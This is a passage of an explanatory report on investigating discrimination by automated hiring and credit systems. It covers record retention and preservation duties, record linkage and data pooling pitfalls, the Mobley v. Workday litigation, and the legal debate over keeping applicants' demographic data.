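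On day 290, the detailed logs from after day 107 still exist, because the deletion program removes each day's logs after 183 days. But those logs describe the model that the supplier installed on day 60, not the one that scored the applicant. The program will keep deleting another day's logs every day until somebody stops it.

The employer probably broke the federal one-year rule on day 183, at least by deleting the score, which related to hiring. In California, it would have had to keep the applicant's automated-decision data for more than three years longer. The deletion schedule would have been risky even under the 180-day filing limit. If the applicant had filed on day 180, the EEOC could have notified the employer as late as day 190, a week after the logs were deleted.

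### When the duty to preserve evidence begins

A discrimination charge extends the retention period for every relevant record, not only the complainant's. Under the federal rule, these records include the application forms and test papers of all other candidates for the same position.

In US courts, the duty to preserve evidence generally begins when a party should reasonably anticipate litigation, which may be before anyone files a charge. If the applicant's lawyer had written on day 100 to allege discrimination, the employer should have suspended the deletion program then, which would have preserved the logs for day 0. A polite request for feedback would probably not have triggered the duty. For complaints between those two cases, an employer has to judge how serious the complaint is, and a court may later disagree.

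In England and Wales, the civil courts have rules on electronic documents. As soon as litigation is in prospect, lawyers must tell their clients to preserve documents, including those they would otherwise delete under a retention policy. Employment tribunals have their own procedure.

Employers often have to give more than one instruction to stop deletion, because the supplier's servers may keep deleting records after the human resources team suspends its own schedule. An employer should therefore tell the supplier in writing what to keep, preferably under a contract that obliges the supplier to comply.

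### How else records disappear

An employer that changes supplier can lose its old records when the contract ends. Under the GDPR, a supplier that handles personal data for a customer must then delete the data or return it, as the customer chooses. An employer that chooses deletion to avoid the cost of an export loses those records. If it exports only names and final results, it probably saves only what it already had and loses the rest.

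Databases can overwrite settings and results as well as applicants' details. A recruiter who changes a pass mark from 65 to 70 may replace the old number, and an application's status may change from "shortlisted" to "rejected" with no trace of the first entry. Checking only that whole records have been retained will not reveal the loss, because the record still exists. A backup may contain the old value, but many organisations overwrite their backups after a few weeks or months.

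A hiring-software company that builds its product on another developer's language model usually has no copy of that model. When the developer withdraws it, neither the employer nor the software company can run it again. None of the rules in the table clearly requires anyone to keep a working copy of the model, although California's four-year rule should at least preserve what it produced.

Sometimes the records survive but nobody can find them. According to IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often cannot show that the policies cover a particular AI system or that anyone knows how to retrieve its logs. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, gives no figures for how often this happens. An employer can check by asking someone to retrieve the full record of one rejection from five months ago.

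The software supplier may hold the scores while the employer holds the outcomes. If the supplier deletes the scores after six months, the employer can still calculate an impact ratio a year later but can't tell whether the software or its own recruiters produced it. A supplier that keeps scores for several years may never learn whom its customers interviewed. Even if both organisations follow sensible retention schedules, there may be no period in which an investigator could obtain both the scores and the outcomes.

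### Who can compel production

In the United States, the EEOC can demand evidence relevant to a charge and can subpoena it. A private claimant normally has to sue first and then request documents through discovery, the process in which the parties to a lawsuit exchange evidence. An employer must produce what is in its "possession, custody, or control", and in many courts this includes records it has a legal right to obtain from a supplier. The wording of the employer's contract with the supplier may therefore decide whether the employer has to hand over the scores. If the employer has no legal right to obtain them, the claimant can ask for a subpoena against the supplier.

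People in the EU and the UK can request their own personal data without suing. A rejected applicant might obtain her score this way if it still exists, but not the other candidates' scores. A request is most useful when made early, because it may alert the employer to a possible dispute before the logs are deleted.

The AI Act gives public bodies that protect fundamental rights, including national equality bodies, a separate power to obtain documentation about AI systems. *Article 77*, on the website artificialintelligenceact.eu, shows the original and amended wording side by side. Originally, these bodies could request documentation about high-risk systems directly, but had to inform the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act. They must now go through that authority, which has to obtain the material from the provider or deployer where necessary and "without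 undue delay". The extra step may slow an investigation, but the amended article covers information as well as documentation, is no longer limited to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and entitles the bodies to a machine-readable format.

Article 77 has applied since August 2026, but equality bodies will probably get little from it about hiring or credit systems for now. It covers material that exists because of the Act, and providers and deployers of those systems have no logging duties until December 2027. The problem will continue after that date for older systems that remain exempt. Equality bodies can still use any powers they have under other laws to request information directly from a company, and the European Union stated in the amending regulation that Article 77 does not limit those powers.

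If the documentation is insufficient, an equality body can ask the market surveillance authority to organise technical testing of a high-risk system. Testing could reveal a great deal if the supplier has not replaced the model since the decision.

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, can also order a company under its supervision to keep any data and documents needed to assess compliance with the AI Act. It would supervise, for example, a company that develops a language model and sells a hiring tool based on it, but not an unrelated employer that buys the tool. So an order could preserve the supplier's scores while the employer deletes its interview results. The AI Office can use the information it collects only for the purposes of the AI Act, so a claimant might still have trouble using the preserved scores in a discrimination case.

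## Joining records from systems that describe decisions differently

Even if an investigator obtains both the supplier's scores and the employer's interview results, the records may not fit together, because each database has its own schema, which defines its fields, what they mean and which values they may take. The supplier might store one row for each score, marked "complete" or "error", while the employer might store one row for each applicant, marked "active" or "closed". Someone has to decide which rows belong together and what "closed" means, and those choices can change the finding.

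### Differences that change the result

An investigator can count people, applications or vacancies. Suppose 100 people in group A submit one application each, and 20 get an interview. In group B, 100 people submit three applications each, and 30 of those people get one interview each.

| Unit counted | Group A | Group B | Group B's rate ÷ group A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 20 of 100 (20%) | 30 of 300 (10%) | 0.50 |
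| People | 20 of 100 (20%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 1.50 |

Both calculations are correct. Counting applications makes more sense if the complaint is about how software scores them, and counting people makes more sense if it is about who gets an interview. Repeat applications also weaken the significance test, which assumes that outcomes are independent. Applications from the same person contain much the same CV, so 300 applications from 100 people are weaker evidence than 300 from 300 people. Averaging across vacancies gives a third answer, because a vacancy with five applicants then counts as much as one with 500.

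Databases also differ in what they record as a rejection. The employer in the earlier example advanced 180 of 600 applicants from group A and 88 of 400 from group B. If 30 of the unsuccessful applicants from group A and 80 from group B never received an answer, counting them as rejected gives an impact ratio of 0.73. Excluding them raises the rates to 31.6% (180 of 570) and 27.5% (88 of 320), and the ratio to 0.87, which is above the four-fifths threshold. Excluding them is reasonable if the employer cancelled their vacancies before considering anyone, but wrong if recruiters ignored them because the software ranked them low.

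Time zones cause less obvious errors. A supplier's server may record Coordinated Universal Time while the employer's database uses local time, so 02:10 on 4 March on the server is 18:10 on 3 March in California. If the employer raised its pass mark at midnight local time, an investigator who joins the records by date alone will put eight hours of applications under the wrong pass mark. The supplier and employer may also use different names for the same version, such as "4.1" and "spring update". If the supplier moved its customers over in stages, the release date does not show which model scored an application during the changeover.

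Demographic categories also change. The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the minimum categories that federal agencies use for race and ethnicity. Its 1997 standard normally asked two questions, one on whether a person was Hispanic or Latino and one on race, with five racial categories. In March 2024 OMB replaced these with a single question that has seven categories:

- American Indian or Alaska Native
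- Asian
- Black or African American
- Hispanic or Latino
- Middle Eastern or North African
- Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander
- White

OMB gave agencies until March 2029 to switch to the revised standard. In 2025 it extended the deadline by six months and began to review the revision. Records from these years may therefore follow either standard.

The 1997 standard classed people of Middle Eastern or North African origin as white. Suppose an employer's old form shows 500 white applicants, of whom 146 (29.2%) advanced. Suppose also that 100 of the 500 would have identified as Middle Eastern or North African on the new form, and that only 18 of those 100 advanced. Their rate was 18%, against 32% for the other 400, which gives an impact ratio of 0.56 that can't be calculated from the old data. An investigator can merge new answers into the old categories but cannot split an old answer of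 "white". Merging is also approximate, because people may answer differently when a form offers them a new option.

Datasets also differ in how they count people who choose several categories. In the EEO-1, the federal report on the make-up of employers' workforces, a person who is both Black and Hispanic has traditionally counted only as Hispanic. Under the 2024 standard, an agency may count that person in both groups. An investigator who combines the two kinds of data without converting them will compare groups of Black applicants that are defined differently. The safest approach is to keep the original answers, use the finest categories that every dataset supports, and analyse newer categories separately for the years that have them.

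### Reconstruction step by step

An investigator should start by listing every system that held records of any part of the decision, including email, backups and the supplier's logs. The list should state who controls each system, which dates it covers, how many rows it has and what one row represents. This often reveals a gap, such as a month with interviews but no scores, while there is still time to ask for another copy.

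Next, the investigator designs a common data model, a single structure for all the datasets. The minimum fields described earlier are a good basis. One row per application usually works. Events need a separate table because the software may score an application twice and a recruiter may open it several times. The model should keep each original value beside the converted one so that another person can check the conversion.

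Field mapping comes next. The investigator writes a rule for turning each source field into a field in the common model:

| Common field | Supplier's data | Employer's data | Mapping rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | Candidate number | Person number and vacancy number | Link the records, because the companies share no number |
| Time of score | Universal time | Nothing | Convert to the employer's local time |
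| Model version | Build number | "Spring update" | Use the build number |
| Final result | Nothing | "Active" or "closed" | Split "closed" into rejected, withdrawn and cancelled, using the reason code |

The investigator should ask the people who used the system what its codes mean, because recruiters may have used a field differently from how the manual describes it. The investigator should then test the rules for translating the codes against cases with a known outcome, for example by reading 50 rejection emails and checking each applicant's status in the database.

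Software can suggest these mappings. *Schema Matching with Large Language Models* (Parciak, Vandevoort and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a general-purpose language model could match fields in health databases using only their names and descriptions. The model found a significant number of the true matches, but it did worse when given too little or too much surrounding information. The researchers concluded that such models could help data engineers get started. Today's models are much stronger, and one with access to the data could look for patterns as well as compare names. But nothing in the label "closed" shows that recruiters also used it for cancelled vacancies, so mappings proposed by AI need the same test against known cases.

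After linking the records, the investigator should check the totals against other sources. Suppose the supplier billed the employer for 1,000 assessments, but the joined data contain only 940 applications. If invoices show that 45 assessments were repeats, 15 applications are still missing. The investigator should compare totals for each month and vacancy as well as for the whole year, because duplicates in one month can hide missing records in another.

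The investigator should log every assumption, with the reason for it, the number of records it affects and the result under the main alternative. The entry for the unanswered applications would read: "Treated silence as rejection; 110 records; impact ratio 0.73, or 0.87 if left out." The other side's expert can then challenge that choice without rebuilding the dataset.

### Linking records without a shared number

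Record linkage means deciding which records in different datasets refer to the same person or decision. Matching exactly on an email address or application number is easiest, but the supplier may have removed both. *A Theory for Record Linkage* (Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter, 1969) sets out the standard statistical method, which weighs each agreement or disagreement between two records by how strongly it suggests that they do or don't match.

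The method needs two probabilities for each field. The probability that the field agrees when both records belong to the same person is m. It is below 1 because people move house and make typing errors. The probability that the field agrees when the records belong to different people is u. The weight for a field that agrees is log2(m/u), and the weight for one that disagrees is log2((1 − m)/(1 − u)). Investigators can estimate m and u from a sample matched by hand or, using a statistical procedure, from the unmatched files.

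Suppose the employer has a record for Maria Garcia and the supplier has one for Maria Garcia Lopez:

| Field | Employer | Supplier | m | u | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First name | Maria | Maria | 0.90 | 0.01 | log2(0.90/0.01) = 6.49 |
| Surname | Garcia | Garcia Lopez | 0.95 | 0.005 | log2(0.05/0.995) = −4.31 |
| ZIP code | 94607 | 94607 | 0.90 | 0.02 | log2(0.90/0.02) = 5.49 |
| Vacancy | Payroll clerk | Payroll clerk | 0.98 | 0.05 | log2(0.98/0.05) = 4.29 |
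| Total | | | | | 11.96 |

Each extra point doubles the strength of the evidence, so a total of 11.96 means that this pattern is about 4,000 times as common among true matches as among other pairs. The pair could still be a false match, because true matches are rare. If each file holds the same 1,000 people, only 1,000 of the million possible pairs are correct, so the odds against any pair are 999 to 1 before the fields are compared. After the comparison, the odds are about 4 to 1 in favour, a probability of roughly 80%. If the surnames had agreed, the total would have been 23.84 and the odds about 15,000 to 1 in favour.

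Fellegi and Sunter use two cut-offs. The software links pairs that score above the upper one and discards pairs that score below the lower one, and a person examines the rest. Adding the scores for each field assumes that, among true matches and among other pairs, agreement on one field does not make agreement on another more likely. Names often break this assumption, because someone called Garcia is more likely than other people to be called Maria, so the total in the example somewhat overstates the evidence. Agreement on a rare surname is stronger evidence than agreement on a common one, and better versions of the method adjust u for how common the name is.

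### When linkage errors differ between groups

If the investigator sets the upper cut-off at 15 and nobody reviews the pairs below it, the software will miss the match for Maria Garcia. People with two surnames, people who changed their name on marriage and people whose names have several English spellings will lose more matches than average. In *Data Linkage*, Bohensky, Jolley and colleagues (2010) reviewed studies of medical record linkage and found that linked and unlinked patients often differed in characteristics such as age, sex and race.

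Such errors can create a disparity or hide one, depending partly on what the investigator does with people who have no match:

| | Group A | Group B | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Linkage creates a disparity* | | | |
| True results | 180 of 600 (30%) | 120 of 400 (30%) | 1.00 |
| Unlinked applicants counted as unsuccessful | 171 of 600 (28.5%) | 90 of 400 (22.5%) | 0.79 |
| *Linkage hides a disparity* | | | |
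| True results | 180 of 600 (30%) | 88 of 400 (22%) | 0.73 |
| Unlinked applicants left out | 171 of 570 (30%) | 84 of 300 (28%) | 0.93 |

In the first case, the employer's file lists every applicant and a separate file lists interviews. The software links 95% of the interviews for group A but 75% for group B, and the investigator assumes that an applicant without a linked interview did not get one. In the second case, the software loses the records of 5% of group A, at the same rate for successful and unsuccessful applicants. In group B, it loses the records of four of the 88 successful applicants but 96 of the 312 unsuccessful ones, perhaps because applicants gave their full legal names only when they came for an interview.

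False links can also make a disparity look smaller. If a fifth of the results linked to group B actually belong to applicants picked at random from the whole pool, group B's measured rate rises slightly, from 22% to about 23%. A lower cut-off finds more true matches but lets in more false ones. An investigator should report the linkage rate for each group and each result, check a sample of links and non-links by hand, and repeat the analysis with stricter and looser cut-offs.

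### Whether to pool the results

After joining the records, an investigator might add together the results from several services or employers. This can produce a disparity that exists in none of them. Suppose two services each treat groups A and B identically, but most of group B applies to the stricter one:

| | Group A approved | Group B approved | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service 1 | 200 of 400 (50%) | 50 of 100 (50%) | 1.00 |
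| Service 2 | 10 of 100 (10%) | 40 of 400 (10%) | 1.00 |
| Both services | 210 of 500 (42%) | 90 of 500 (18%) | 0.43 |

As in the earlier example of the raised pass mark, the gap comes only from how the applications were distributed. Four fifths of group A applied to service 1, so group A's pooled rate is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. Group B's proportions are reversed, so its pooled rate is 18%. Statisticians use the term Simpson's paradox for cases where a gap in pooled data disappears or reverses when the data are separated.

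An investigator can combine the services without making this mistake by calculating how many approvals group B would have received at each service's overall rate. Half of 100 is 50 and a tenth of 400 is 40, for a total of 90, which is the number group B received. Stratified analysis is especially useful when each employer is too small to test alone, because a small shortfall at each of 50 employers can add up to strong evidence.

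Pooling is still right for measuring who gets approved overall, especially if the organisation decides where people apply. If its website sends most of group B to service 2, the 42% and 18% measure the effect of that routing, and comparing people only within each service would leave out the practice under investigation. US law lets a claimant treat a decision-making process as one practice if its elements cannot be separated for analysis. If applicants chose the services themselves, the pooled gap is poor evidence against either service's approval software.

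Pooling can also hide discrimination, because one employer's bias against a group may cancel out another employer's bias in its favour. Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, describes Stanford University research that found a hiring tool can pass a bias audit in aggregate while systematically screening out some groups.

### Mobley v. Workday

Most of these problems arise in *Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit in the federal court in San Francisco. Workday sells software that employers use to advertise jobs and collect and process applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has a disability, sued the company in February 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used the software and was rejected each time. The court dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but allowed his disparate impact claims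 to continue. It found it plausible that employers had delegated part of their hiring to Workday's tools.

In May 2025, the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) expanded the case into a collective action, a lawsuit that other people can choose to join. It covers people protected by the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, meaning those aged 40 and over, who applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations". The order allowed lawyers to notify other applicants, more than 15,000 of whom have since joined, but it did not decide whether Workday had discriminated.

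Workday replied that it makes no recommendations, so nobody could have been denied one. Judge Rita Lin set three conditions for an applicant to count as having been denied a recommendation: Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application; the result was something other than a recommendation to hire; and either the employer received that result or Workday automatically rejected the applicant.

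Applying this definition means mapping the software's labels to it. One feature, Candidate Skills Match, compares the skills in an application with those in the job posting and reports "strong", "good", "fair", "low", "pending" or "unable to score". Lin wrote that a "low" score could count as the denial of a recommendation, but left the parties to discuss whether anything below "strong" would. "Pending" and "unable to score" are harder to place because they do not describe how well the applicant fits the job. If the software more often failed to read older applicants' CVs, leaving out applicants labelled "unable to score" would remove some of the people it had disadvantaged.

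An investigator would also have to separate Workday's scores from rules set by employers. Workday told the court in March 2025 that a customer can, for example, configure the software to reject everyone unwilling to relocate. Lin agreed that the collective excludes people screened only by an employer's own criteria, and compared using the software that way to using a spreadsheet. An employer's database might mark a person as rejected in either case, so the investigator would also need the reason for the rejection.

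The applicants' evidence on timing has similar gaps. Mobley and the first four people to join cited rejection emails that arrived soon after they applied or outside business hours, which could suggest that no person had read the applications. Workday objected that the four did not give their own time zones or the employers'. It added that employers can reject applicants in batches and can choose whether an automatic email goes out at once or later. A rejection at 3 a.m. could therefore come from an AI decision, an employer's relocation rule or a recruiter in another country. An event log with separate entries for the score, the rejection and the email might show which it was.

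#### What the records lack

Workday argued that it could not determine applicants' ages. The US District Court for the Northern District of California thought that graduation years or employment history would often serve as substitutes, but these can be missing or misleading. According to Workday's brief, Jill Hughes testified that she always omits dates of education and employment when she can. Richard Lieb, who is over 40, received his degree in 2015 and listed work only from 2017. An investigator who assumed that people graduate at about 22 would estimate that he was in his early thirties.

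Many of the other facts exist but are spread across companies. The employers know whom they rejected and why. Workday hosts the applicants' data, though its contracts generally forbid it to look at that data. Lin noted that the contracts make an exception for court orders, that Workday can see which customers have enabled AI features, and that it can retrieve an applicant's Candidate Skills Match score if the customer consents.

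The applicants' lawyers were slow to ask those employers for evidence. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Requiring Plaintiffs' Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (2026), they received Workday's customer list on 7 October 2025 but had sent no third-party subpoenas by mid-January. They said they were still waiting for Workday's bias audit data and that Workday had produced other material late. Lin accepted that Workday was still producing material, but said the evidence strongly suggested that the lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel". Some evidence may therefore be missing because nobody requested it in time.

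In June 2026, Sellers reports, Lin refused to dismiss claims under California law and a claim that the software uses signs of disability, such as gaps in employment history. She dismissed on procedural grounds a claim about Asian American applicants. In July, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, she refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling that job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination law.

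#### The applicants' argument

On 14 September 2026 the applicants asked Lin to certify the lawsuit as a class action, which can bind everyone who fits a definition, even if they don't each join. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), citing a Reuters report, gives their main arguments. The applicants say Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing workforces, so it may learn to favor people who resemble current staff. They also argue that the software could have inferred Mobley's race from his degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black institution. Workday disputes the claim about training and says its tools consider only job qualifications.

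They argue that the applicants can be treated as a group because Workday's AI is one policy that affected them all. In an earlier motion, quoted by HR Dive, they argued that it was reasonable to attribute "any systematic disparate impact in the scoring of applicants" to Workday's use of algorithmic tools. Lin accepted a version of this argument in 2025, when she was assessing mainly allegations. She reasoned that statistics can prove a common policy's net effect even if the policy has a larger effect at some employers than at others, and none at a few. She compared the case to one about promotions at Costco, in which the company's expert wanted to analyse each region separately but the court found national figures appropriate.

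#### Workday's argument

On 10 November 2026 Workday opposed the class action and asked Lin to break up the age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises both filings. Workday argues that there is no single policy, because the applicants challenge three features: Candidate Skills Match; Spotlight, which measures how well an application fits a vacancy; and Fetch, which finds past applicants for recruiters. Two companies built and trained them on different data, and each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. Workday says that more than 11,500 organisations use its software and that their recruiters and managers, not Workday, decide whom to reject.

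Workday also argues there is no evidence that its AI scored the overwhelming majority of the people in the age collective. It says the applicants' expert gave no opinion on causation and did not analyse age, because the data from discovery contained no ages. It points out that applicants described the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and at nearly 500 that had not.

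#### Weighing the two sides

The missing ages are a serious problem for the applicants. The 15,000 members of the collective can supply their own dates of birth, but they are all at least 40, and calculating an impact ratio also requires results for younger applicants who were subject to the same features. Those younger applicants have no reason to join the lawsuit, so the lawyers would need ages from employers or estimates for everyone in the comparison.

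The comparison between the 112 employers and the others is weaker than it looks. BIN 1230 reports that, according to testimony the applicants cite, employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday Recruiting in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers. That is about eight offers for every 100 applications, so most applications would end in rejection or no reply whether or not the software was biased. To assess bias, an investigator would need to compare the failure rates of older and younger applicants, both where the features were on and where they were off. Those 112 employers may also have had the features on for only some vacancies or some months.

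Workday has a stronger point about the three features. Scores from Spotlight and Candidate Skills Match might use different scales, and Fetch concerns people who applied for an earlier job, so a combined rate could mix different practices as well as different employers. Older applicants might also apply more often to employers that reject nearly everyone, as group B did in the example of the two services. Lin's reasoning about Costco answers the objection that effects vary between employers, but investigators still need to compare applicants for similar jobs, separately for each feature.

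The dates when employers enabled Workday's Candidate Skills Match could allow a better comparison. Suppose that at one employer, 15% of younger applicants and 12% of older ones advanced in the year before it enabled the feature, and 14% of younger applicants and 8% of older ones advanced in the year after. The gap would have doubled from three percentage points to six. If the jobs and applicants had stayed much the same, and the pattern recurred at many employers, the wider gap would be good evidence that the feature was responsible. If the gap did not change, that would support Workday.

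Lin is due to hear both of Workday's challenges on 9 March 2027. If she breaks up the collective, its members will have to pursue their age claims individually, and each will need to find out from an employer or Workday whether a challenged feature scored their application.

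## Whether organisations should keep demographic data

The applicants suing Workday have struggled to show an effect on older people because the data they received contained no ages. An organisation can avoid this problem by asking people about their protected characteristics and keeping the answers. But it then holds a file that hackers could steal and that its own staff could use to discriminate.

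People who test automated systems for bias have faced this dilemma for years. For *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (2021), McKane Andrus and colleagues interviewed 38 people who worked on algorithmic fairness or in related jobs. Many lacked the demographic data they felt they needed. Some had no personal data of any kind, while others had a legal duty to collect demographic data and test for discrimination. Andrus and colleagues left open whether a company should hold such data at all and, if so, when. In *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness* (2022), Andrus and Sarah Villeneuve described a further risk, that whole communities may lose the ability to define for themselves what counts as unfair treatment.

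Companies have since found better ways to protect demographic data, and the EU has allowed more of them to use it for testing. In the United States, however, the federal government now argues that collecting this data may itself be unlawful.

The argument for keeping demographic data has three premises:

1. Nobody can measure a disparity among the people an organisation assessed without knowing which groups they belong to.
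2. Asking people later gives worse data than asking them when they apply.
3. The organisation can contain the risks of holding the answers.

### Measuring a disparity without group data

An investigator can test a system without knowing anyone's group, for example by changing the name on an application and comparing the outputs, as described earlier. But such a test does not show how many real applicants lost an interview because of the software. An investigator can also estimate people's groups from their names and addresses, but this introduces errors.

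Rachel Morrison, a former EEOC attorney at the conservative Ethics and Public Policy Center, points out that the agency investigates religious and pregnancy discrimination although its annual reports contain no data on either. This is a fair point about disparate treatment, which a manager's email may be enough to prove, but it is less persuasive about a screening system that rejects thousands of people without explanation.

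The usefulness of demographic data also depends on whom they describe. In the EEO-1, employers count their workers by sex, race and ethnicity in ten broad job categories (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*). The form does not count rejected applicants, so nobody can calculate a selection rate from it. The EEOC has used the reports to set enforcement priorities and inform some investigations, according to PBS. An investigator still needs applicants' data to find out what a screening system did.

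### Asking people later

Suppose the employer with 1,000 applicants never asked about group membership, and an investigator writes to all of them a year later. The true impact ratio is 0.73. People who advanced are easier to reach, and some now work there, so 80% of them reply from each group. Rejected applicants reply less often, and the result depends on which of them do:

| Who replies among rejected applicants | Group A's apparent rate | Group B's apparent rate | Impact ratio |
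|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of group A, 40% of group B | 144 of 228 (63%) | 70 of 195 (36%) | 0.57 |
| 20% of group A, 10% of group B | 144 of 228 (63%) | 70 of 101 (69%) | 1.10 |

In the first case, rejected members of group B suspect discrimination and are keen to help. In the second, they distrust the investigator. The investigator would see only the replies, so could not tell which case had occurred.

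People can also decline to answer when asked at the time of application, but they don't yet know the result, so their choice is less likely to depend on it.

Collecting demographic data later works better when the people concerned are still employees, or when the complaint involves a characteristic that nobody routinely records. When the EEOC investigated the University of Pennsylvania, it requested information about Jewish identity because the EEO-1 does not cover it. Chai Feldblum, a former EEOC commissioner, cited that case to Fortune (2026) as an example of what the agency can still request. She expected investigators to have more trouble if employers stopped collecting race and sex data for a time.

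### Containing the risks

If an employer stores applicants' race beside their scores, recruiters can easily see it. *EEOC Proposes to Rescind All EEO Reporting and Recordkeeping Requirements* (Paretti, Gokturk and Goldstein, 2026) advises employers to make demographic questions voluntary, to use the answers only for reporting and self-audits, and never to use them in an employment decision. An employer can enforce much of this advice by denying recruiters access to the answers.

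Internal rules offer less protection against a government. Dutch population registers recorded religion before the Second World War, and the German occupiers used them to find Jews. That history helps explain why the University of Pennsylvania objected to compiling lists of Jewish staff, even for an investigation into antisemitism. An organisation cannot promise what a later government or owner will do with its data, so it can only limit how much it keeps and for how long.

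Data breaches are a more ordinary danger. In 2025 the security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry guessed the password "123456" and got into a hiring platform that Paradox.ai ran for McDonald's, where they could see applicants' names and contact details. The exposure would have been much worse if the same database had also held race, religion and disability. Storing demographic data separately limits the damage from one weak password, provided the thief cannot also get the key that links it to applicants' names.

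Demographic labels can also be wrong. The EEOC (2026) recounts that it originally told employers to classify workers by looking at them, and first stated a preference for self-identification in 2005. It also repeatedly reclassified people with origins in the Indian subcontinent. They were in none of the minority groups on its first form, were counted as white on some forms in the 1970s, and were counted as Asian or Pacific Islander on the EEO-1 from 1978.

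Random errors usually make a disparity look smaller. If the employer mislabels a random 10% of each group, group A's apparent selection rate falls from 30% to 29.4% and group B's rises from 22% to 23.1%, so the impact ratio rises from 0.73 to 0.79. Errors that differ between successful and rejected applicants could move the ratio in either direction. Self-identification reduces the problem.

Applicants' distrust is harder to address, because they cannot check an employer's promise that recruiters will never see their answers. Some will leave the questions blank, and an employer that requires answers may lose applicants. Having an outside organisation hold the data might reassure some of them.

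### What the law requires, forbids and permits

The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act requires US mortgage lenders to ask applicants for their ethnicity, race and sex and to report the answers with the outcome of each application, including rejections. If someone applies in person and declines to answer, the lender must record its own judgement based on the person's appearance or surname. Larger lenders also report the credit score, the scoring model and the result from any automated underwriting system. Regulators therefore receive much of the record of each decision together with the applicant's demographic data, although the public version omits some of these fields.

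Under the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, US employers should keep records showing how their selection procedures affect applicants by race, sex and ethnicity. Employers with more than 100 workers should check each job for adverse impact at least once a year, for every group that makes up at least 2% of the local labour force or their own workforce. If they find adverse impact, they should keep data on each component of the selection process. These records are much more useful for investigating a screening system than the EEO-1 workforce report.

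For most other US credit, Regulation B does nearly the reverse and generally forbids a lender to ask about an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. Congress and the regulators wanted to stop lenders from using the answers, but the ban also leaves anyone investigating a credit card model without demographic labels. A lender may ask in order to run a self-test, a voluntary check on its own compliance, but it may soon have less reason to do so. In April 2026, the White House was reviewing a rewrite of Regulation B that would end the use of disparate impact, according to Bloomberg Government's *CFPB Rule Defanging Fair Lending Enforcement Hits White House* (2026).

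In the EU and the UK, Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits organisations from processing "special categories" of data unless an exception applies. These categories include racial or ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. They do not include sex or age, so an employer can usually keep that data under the GDPR's ordinary rules.

The exceptions to Article 9 help less than they might appear to:

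- **Explicit consent.** Consent must be free, and a job applicant may reasonably fear that refusing will count against them.
- **Legal claims.** An organisation can process the data where a claim makes this necessary. That helps it preserve existing answers once a dispute begins, but hardly justifies questioning every applicant in case one arises.
- **Substantial public interest.** This exception needs a basis in EU or national law, and countries differ. The UK's Data Protection Act 2018 allows organisations to monitor equality of opportunity using data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation. They may not use the data for decisions about a particular person, and anyone can tell them in writing to stop using theirs.

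As adopted in 2024, Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act let providers of high-risk systems process special-category data where "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. An employer that only used such a system (a "deployer") could not rely on this permission. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to move the permission to a new Article 4a, extend it to deployers and to other AI systems and models, and require only that the processing be "necessary". The Council and the Parliament agreed to the wider scope but kept the "strictly necessary" test, and the Digital Omnibus on AI enacted that compromise in July 2026.

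The permission is poorly suited to later investigations. An organisation must first show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not suffice. It must restrict access, may not pass the data to others, and must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. A company could therefore test its model in 2027, delete the labels as required, and have none left when a rejected applicant sues in 2028. It should at least keep the test results, broken down by model version. The Act also leaves the choice to the company, so a company that prefers not to know about a disparity can decline to collect the data.

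### The American rollback

The federal government began with its own contractors in January 2025, when President Trump revoked Executive Order 11246, the basis since 1965 for the affirmative action rules they had to follow. In April 2025 he ordered agencies to "deprioritize" enforcement based on disparate impact. The Justice Department issued its opinion against the Uniform Guidelines on 9 June 2026. *EEOC Rescission of Data Collection Leaves White House Review* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports that on the same day the White House finished reviewing the EEOC's plan to end the EEO-1.

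Two weeks later the same White House office renewed its approval of record-keeping under the Uniform Guidelines until June 2029. DirectEmployers (2026), an employers' association, noted that this duty is separate from the EEO-1 and advised contractors to treat their collection of applicants' data as "fully in effect".

#### The EEOC's proposal

On 21 July 2026 the EEOC voted 2–1 to propose ending the EEO-1 and the similar reports that unions, schools, and state and local governments file. The proposal would also end the duties to keep records for those reports and remove race and sex from the lists of applicants for apprenticeships. It would keep the general duty to preserve personnel records, and the EEOC could still request demographic data while investigating a charge.

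The constitutional argument begins with strict scrutiny, the test US courts apply when government classifies people by race. A classification survives only if it is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The EEOC reasons that its reports require employers to classify all their workers, even though most of these employers face no discrimination charge in a given year. It considers requesting the data during an investigation more narrowly tailored, so it provisionally concludes that the reports may be unconstitutional.

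Courts have not always equated counting people by race with treating them differently. In *Morales v. Daley* (2000), a federal court in Texas upheld the race question in the US census, reasoning that collecting the information was different from using it to discriminate. The comparison is imperfect because census respondents describe themselves, whereas employers report on their staff. But the ruling suggests that the EEOC could lose this argument if someone challenged a final rule.

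The proposed alternative also works only if the data exist. An employer that has never asked applicants about race cannot give the EEOC that data, however precise the request, and has none to preserve under the general duty.

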